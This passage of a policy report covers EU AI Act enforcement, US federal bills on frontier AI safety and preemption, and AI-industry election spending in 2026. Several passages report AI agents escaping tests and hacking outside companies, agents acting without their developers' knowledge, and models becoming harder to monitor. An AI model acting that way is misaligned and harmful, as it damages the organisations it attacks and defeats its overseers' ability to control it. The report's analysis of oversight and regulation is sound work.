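Because the drafters needed companies to sign the Code, the companies had influence even over provisions they made no specific requests about. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters wanted to offer them just enough to get them to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

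About 26 companies signed the code at the start (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet (2025). Meta had made a similar complaint about the second draft and threatened not to sign without significant changes. The experts softened the text, but not enough for Meta. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it does not have to use the methods set out in the Code.

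Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. The company must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. This fits its record in the United States, where Musk supported SB 1047 and xAI went to court over a California law on disclosing training data. xAI seems to object less to rules on catastrophic risk than to rules on its data or its model's opinions.

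### What the Omnibus postponed

A year after the Code, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. They postponed those duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

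According to Legal 500, the official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The new dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the standards are delayed further. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 did some of that work early for no benefit, much like companies in Colorado that had prepared for a law the state then replaced.

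The campaign groups believed the technology industry was behind the package. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EUs roll back of digital rights* compared the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of large companies and their associations. Such similarities justify investigation, but missing standards and authorities would have hindered enforcement even without lobbying, and comparing positions can't separate the two causes of the delay. The comparison therefore doesn't show that any particular frontier developer secured the delay.

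The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect shortly after the first reports that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies. The Commission can evaluate models, demand documents, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict a model's sale and, in extreme cases, recall it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far more than SB 53 allows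 for a single violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative, so the requests marked a change of approach.

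By September the Commission's tone had hardened. A spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient.

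On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Google had disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test, but the reports of the November questions mention only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

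Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could open investigations later. "Investigating" is therefore accurate in the everyday sense, but the known steps were still preliminary. She said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission did not have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty can't bring those cases to light unless developers must also monitor their agents closely enough to notice an incident.

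The Code's deadlines for first incident reports range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. California allows 15 days for most incidents but only 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent.

### Does the Act cover testing?

The companies' agents escaped during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at that stage. Some think its exemption for research prevents the Commission from acting on testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for instance through a cyberattack. Both statements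 appear in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

Regnier's interpretation makes more sense as policy, because an attacked company suffers the same damage whether the attacking model is on sale or still in a laboratory. But one of the Act's main authors disagrees with him, which suggests that the text is unclear, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to ask a court to decide. The Hugging Face attack also left officials in California uncertain, but because of the lack of injuries rather than the model's stage of development.

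The four legislators also regretted that the EU had dropped a separate AI liability proposal that would have made it easier to hold providers responsible for harm. Without it, victims would have to rely mainly on older laws, as in California.

### Can the AI Office check what companies file?

The AI Office employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, and they have other work besides examining frontier models. Benifei said staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, agreed that the office needed far more people and technical expertise.

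With that staff, the office can read safety documents, compare them with each other and with press reports, and ask further questions, as it did in November. Mätzler reports that it has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A whistleblower could tell the office about an incident that management had missed or concealed, which it could not learn from reading the documents.

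Checking a developer's technical claims is much harder. Suppose a company reports that its model failed every test of whether it could help make a biological weapon. To verify this, the office would need access to the model, a secure place to run it, and specialists who could tell whether the company had tried hard enough to bring out the dangerous capability. The Commission has the legal power to run such evaluations but was still building its own secure test environments in September.

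Access can also depend on the US government. Washington had restricted distribution of Anthropic's Mythos model outside the United States, and the EU's cybersecurity agency could test it only after months of negotiation, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. An EU official said this could happen again. The Commission could respond by keeping such a model off the European market, but that would not help it find out what the model can do, and would offer little protection against an agent attacking European computers from a laboratory in California.

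In an open letter in November, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to address this weakness. They noted that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and called for the EU to develop ways to verify claims about computing use and test results. They are right to prioritise verification. The office can already impose large fines for false or incomplete information, but for now it relies heavily on the companies, their outside evaluators and the press to find such errors.

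## The US Congress and the attempt to override state AI laws

Members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried since 2025 to override state AI laws, but by December 2026 they had not displaced any state AI safety law. The first proposal would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years and created no federal rules. Later bills proposed federal safety rules in exchange for limits on the states, and the three leading bills of December 2026 would let states keep stricter laws.

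### Floors and ceilings

New York requires AI developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and California within 15 days. Suppose Congress also set a 15-day deadline. If the federal law were a floor, it would preempt a state law that allowed 30 days but not New York's, which is stricter. If it were a ceiling, New York could no longer require a report before the fifteenth day. California's deadline would survive in both cases.

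Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which would invalidate even a state law identical to the federal one. Critics often call this a ceiling too, but it is more drastic, because California would lose its 15-day rule as well.

A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. New York's deadline is short, but the state counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. If the federal law had a longer deadline and a broader definition, it would be unclear which law was more protective, or who would decide. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question. Comparing the laws clause by clause would preserve New York's deadline, but comparing them as a whole might not.

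### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That wording covered hiring tools as well as frontier models. Under the moratorium, California could still have passed SB 53 that September but probably could not have enforced it.

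Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike a provision from a budget bill if it has too little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to a federal programme that pays for broadband. A state could then have kept its AI laws by giving up the money. A later compromise shortened the moratorium to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, and it never took effect.

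Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the vote as a defeat for technology companies but does not name any frontier developer that had asked for the moratorium.

### The executive branch tries without Congress

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also withheld part of the same broadband money from any state with "onerous" AI laws. Five months earlier, senators had refused to attach a similar condition to that money.

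An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed this out within days. But the administration could still influence states through lawsuits and money. In the following months, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado and the White House opposed Utah's bill.

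The White House followed on 20 March 2026 with a framework of non-binding recommendations, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection". Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), welcomed its emphasis on American leadership in AI but warned that a restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk" might invite legal challenges.

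On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reports that the statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under implied preemption, federal law displaces a conflicting state law even though Congress never said so. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, and a court can disagree.

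The FTC's example was also out of date, since Colorado had replaced its act seven weeks earlier. The theory seems weaker against frontier laws, because it is hard to see how publishing a safety framework would conflict with a federal ban on deceiving consumers.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt to trade federal safety rules for preemption. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft with no legal force.

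The safety rules closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, and all frontier developers would have had to report incidents within 15 days. The main addition was a federal licence for independent verification organisations, which would have examined each large developer every six months.

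In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. The draft would also have overridden a California law on disclosing training data.

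The line between development and use is hard to draw. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to children would probably have survived. But if it required a company to train its chatbot differently, the company could have argued that the law regulated development. Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Utah's Doug Fiefia, wrote on 16 June that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

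Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the preemption a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. That seems fair, because California already imposed many of the draft's duties on the largest developers. The draft's main benefit would have been the audits, and for three years states would have lost the power to fix gaps in their laws.

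The draft's limits on state powers would have expired after three years, and so would the authority of CAISI, the federal body in charge of licensing the verifiers. If Congress had not acted by then, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal system lost its licensing body.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the two introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors, two from each party.

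Like the state laws, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it sorts developers into tiers based partly on how much they spend on AI. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* and the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

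| Tier | Money over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

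Because the FRONTIER Act counts spending, it covers companies that the state laws mostly miss. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would need a safety framework under the Act, but not under the state laws, which set their threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Conversely, a company that earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI would owe the full state duties, but not the duties the bill sets for its large tier.

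The bill creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. If better methods made a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### Audits and verification

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer follows its own framework. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not reduce its risk of penalties by promising very little, as it can in California.

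A verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass, although many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster unacceptable. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk, and the developer knows far more than the verifier about the benefits it expects.

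The bill partly offsets the pressure on verifiers to please their clients. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection, so a lenient verifier could lose its whole business. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer did not make.

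### Incidents and emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control of a frontier model is a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack, which California said fell below its reporting threshold, would probably have counted. So would the theft of a model's weights. A post titled *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the reporting deadline at 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. Breaking the reporting or audit rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

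If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use:

1. A verifier that finds such a risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. It lasts 45 days, and the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
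3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

A developer that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, so the penalty for a single violation lasting 90 days could reach $900 million. Wilful defiance would be a crime. The bill would also protect developers by barring any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

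Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a different emergency power on the same day. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, which began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

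### Section 9(b)

The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act is narrower than the one in the June draft. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate the companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's summary gives no expiry date for the clause, whereas the June draft's freeze would have lapsed after three years.

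The word "new" leaves it unclear whether the bill would override existing state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, reads the clause as giving federal law precedence over new state laws. On that reading, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California could not adopt the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's experts recommended. But Trahan's summary describes the clause as aimed at statutes like the existing California, New York and Illinois laws, which suggests that those would be overridden too. A developer facing a penalty in New York would have good reason to argue in court for the second reading.

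### The floor bills of November and December

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would preempt only weaker state laws, "to create a federal floor". California could then adopt its 48-hour deadline. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, so Trahan may have lost her main Republican partner by making them.

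Two other bills appeared within weeks. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The table draws mainly on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

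| | FRONTIER, July version | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE AI draft | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models or precautions | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verifiers |
| Condition for releasing a model | No approval needed | No binding federal safety standards | The model must meet government standards | The developer needs a licence for the model |
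| Recursive self-improvement | No direct limits | Disclosure and audits | CAISI can limit the pace and require human oversight | No direct limits |
| Stricter state laws | No new ones in three areas | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The SAFE AI Act would change the most. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies, so Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI under such a law. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their next contract, but the government would have to recruit enough of them, and the EU's AI Office already struggles to find experts.

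Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other duties would start after 18 months, in September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. Until then, the state laws would matter more than the federal one. This is a practical reason for a federal law that takes effect slowly to set a floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed.

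The Senate had no agreed alternative. In September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed a revived safety bill from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz among the bills that senators had announced but not yet introduced. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework based on six principles, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

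Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump can still veto what they pass. In September he mocked AI executives for asking for rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

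### What companies and campaigners asked for

Anthropic made the most detailed requests. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. That list is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

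In keeping with the company's earlier preference for a federal law, Anthropic's draft would also have preempted some state laws.

The draft shares much with the FRONTIER Act, including the emergency power and the 72-hour deadline for evaluators to report an imminent risk. But the act came three months before the press report, and Anthropic said it had promoted the underlying proposals since June, the month Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft. The order of events is too uncertain to credit Anthropic with any clause.

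By 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for much more. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his outline for legislation included mandatory safety thresholds, evaluators inside companies and government power to block models that fail independent tests. It also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still opposed a pause or a ban. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently, replied that slowing down was not enough.

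The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the pace of development resembles Amodei's proposal. He had been calling publicly for a slower pace since September, before the bill's sponsors published anything. But other people had called for the same thing, and there is no record of Anthropic requesting this clause.

OpenAI has preferred federal to state regulation since it opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei's call in September to slow down. Common Dreams describes the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI as less detailed than Amodei's. At the conference Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. Large developers give up little by supporting disclosure, since California already requires it.

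Among the trade groups, NetChoice comes closest to a documented success. In June it supported the Great American AI Act in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for company data. That draft would have made every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a verifier twice a year. The FRONTIER Act, seven weeks later, would require only a yearly audit for most of them. But the largest developers would have to give verifiers access to unredacted records at any time, the kind of demand NetChoice had objected to. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour had all opposed the June draft, so the sponsors had many reasons besides NetChoice's objections to change it.

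Campaign groups wanted a federal floor well before the bills contained one. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Encode, asked Senate leaders for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and "a strong floor" that let states go further. Trahan switched to a floor two months later. The campaigners may have influenced the switch, but so may the election held in between, because Democrats were about to control the House and had less need for Republican votes.

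### One national rule or state experiments

To support the case for a single national rule, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He attributed about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue, assuming that companies would adopt AI faster and become more productive.

Nearly 94% of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow the adoption of AI. If the federal government collects about 17 cents in tax on each dollar of economic output, raising $561 billion in revenue requires roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output. Removing state laws could add that much only if they were a heavy burden. Of the 1,134 state AI bills that CCIA counted in 2025, only 131 became law.

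The estimate is also of little use for judging AI safety law, because it covers state AI laws of every kind. Laws like SB 53 bind only a few developers and do not regulate the shops, hospitals and banks whose adoption of AI would produce the extra tax revenue. A study of these laws alone would have to estimate the developers' compliance costs, which are probably small compared with the cost of training their models.

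Schruers had better arguments at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Keith reports that Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use for this. A company cannot resolve such a conflict by following the strictest state's law. Schruers also said that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses, some of which might leave a state. Both problems are real, but neither is common in AI safety law, where the state rules are compatible and apply mainly to very large companies.

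Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his Utah bill next year, defended the states as "laboratories of democracy". There is some support for this in the federal drafts, since most of their safety rules came from the states. But states cannot easily test whether a safety law prevents catastrophes, because a developer releases the same model in all of them. If Illinois requires an audit and Utah does not, people in Utah get the audited model too. States can still test how well a law works in practice, such as whether a 72-hour deadline produces useful reports. Fiefia himself told the panel that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a matter for the federal government, and that states should keep authority over issues such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud.

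Butler suggested, as a compromise, that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. Companies would get nearly uniform rules, since states would have little reason to add their own. For AI safety, matching the strongest protections would mean adopting at least New York's 72-hour deadline, Illinois's yearly audit and the whistleblower protections of California and Illinois. The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes close on the first two. But if a state found a gap that Congress had missed, Section 9(b) of the Act would require the state to wait for Congress to fix it.

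## The 2026 US elections: AI money and changing coalitions

Two rival networks of political committees spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state AI laws, and Public First wanted stricter rules. Democrats won both houses on 3 November. The networks' spending had little visible effect on who won and no documented effect so far on the text of any AI safety law.

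### What super PACs may do

Courts saw no risk of corruption in spending that is not coordinated with a candidate, so they allowed super PACs to raise unlimited sums, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). Super PACs may not accept money from foreign nationals or federal contractors, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance.

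Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Both AI networks include such a nonprofit, called a 501(c)(4) after a section of the tax code. Supporting or opposing candidates cannot be its primary activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that it must spend less than half its money on such work.

### The two networks

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the launch of Leading the Future in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, then founded Public First to oppose it. The table draws on Citation Needed's *Networks*, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles FEC filings, and Anthropic's announcements of its gifts in February and July 2026.

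| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One federal framework that overrides stricter state rules | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption unless Congress passes stronger rules |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
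| Largest known personal gifts | $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman | $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Known company gifts | $100,000 from Perplexity | $40 million from Anthropic to the nonprofit, which may not use it to influence elections |

Filings list the large gifts to Leading the Future under personal names, though news reports often describe the money as OpenAI's or Andreessen Horowitz's. Brockman's gift therefore shows what OpenAI's president wanted, which may differ from what the company asked for. He dropped plans to give another $25 million amid protests from OpenAI staff, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

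Anthropic donated as a company, but only its employees' personal donations could pay for election advertisements. The super PAC Public First raised $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, and more than 90% of it came from Anthropic employees, including Amodei, according to the PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

Anthropic's restricted gifts can still make more election spending possible. If Public First Action spends $100 million, including $40 million from Anthropic, it can put almost $50 million from other donors into elections. Without Anthropic's money, it would spend $60 million in total and could put just under $30 million into elections.

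Neither network is fully transparent. Anthropic disclosed the restriction on its first gift only after a journalist asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contractors' donations, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Until then, many news outlets had assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements, which made Public First look stronger than it was. Public First's nonprofit also supplied about three-quarters of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC raised by the end of September, according to Transformer, and voters cannot tell who gave the nonprofit that money.

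The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed an FEC complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding whom they paid by sending over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum (2026)). The two groups' advertisements could also be unclear about AI. One for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, praised "American technology investment" without mentioning AI directly (Gold (2025)).

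### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He was far from the front-runner when Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, says the attention helped his campaign. Bores presented himself as an obstacle to the industry's "quest for unbridled control". Think Big ran an advertisement about his past work with the data company Palantir. Bores sent a letter calling the advertisement's claims false and demanding that the group stop, but it continued its campaign (City & State (2026)).

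Reports of the sums differ because they count different groups and dates. The FEC filings give these totals for the two networks:

| | By about 10 June | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big, against Bores | $6.46 million | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | $3.90 million | $15.03 million |

The June figures come from Think Big's *FEC Schedule E* (2026) and Jobs and Democracy PAC's *FEC Schedule E* (2026). The final figures come from Transformer's tracker and *Think Big* (2026).

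*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, about $1.9 million less than the sum of their final totals. Leading the Future gave a similar figure for the pro-Bores side alone, telling The New Republic for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* that "Anthropic and its allies" had spent $21 million through five groups. According to Transformer, two groups outside Public First's network had spent about $2.5 million for Bores by 4 June. Adding this to Public First's spending gives at least $17.5 million, roughly twice what Think Big spent against him.

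Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to read as a vote against regulating AI. A shortage of money cannot explain the loss, because Bores's supporters spent more than his opponents did.

The attacks may still have lost Bores votes. Think Big began advertising in December, while almost three-quarters of Public First's money for him arrived after the filings of 10 June. By then many voters had probably formed an opinion of him. Measuring the effect would require polls from before and after the advertisements, or a comparison with similar voters who did not see them. Without such evidence, Leading the Future cannot claim that its opposition caused his defeat.

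The campaign may also have been meant to frighten other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for technology regulation, said the network wanted to "intimidate" them into not "sticking their necks out on AI safety". If so, it partly backfired. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days in late June. Its organisers attributed this to anger at attacks on candidates who favour regulation (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the network in October.

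### The results in November

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them won (85%). Public First backed 17, and 10 won (59%). NDTV Profit reported these counts while two of the races on Leading the Future's list were still undecided.

The percentages are a poor measure of which network spent its money better, because Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 48 candidates who each have an 85% chance of winning should expect about 41 victories, even if its advertisements change no votes. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the money went to primaries, which often decide who will hold the seat. The count of candidates backed also leaves out Leading the Future's most expensive campaign, because that campaign opposed Bores instead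 of supporting his rival.

Most Republicans in the closest races who had support from either network lost, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Their defeats may have had little to do with AI, because there was a national swing to the Democrats. Leading the Future was more exposed to that swing because it spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

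In the general election, its committees spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Estimates range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. About half came from Building the Future, a committee that formed so late that its filings to the end of September listed no donors (Transformer). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

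*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports Carson's conclusion that "being pro-data center can't help you". The result is consistent with that, but Democrats also won in Texas and other places where they had long struggled. In South Carolina, about $5 million was not enough to save a candidate in a bad year for her party, but the result does not show how many votes she lost over data centres.

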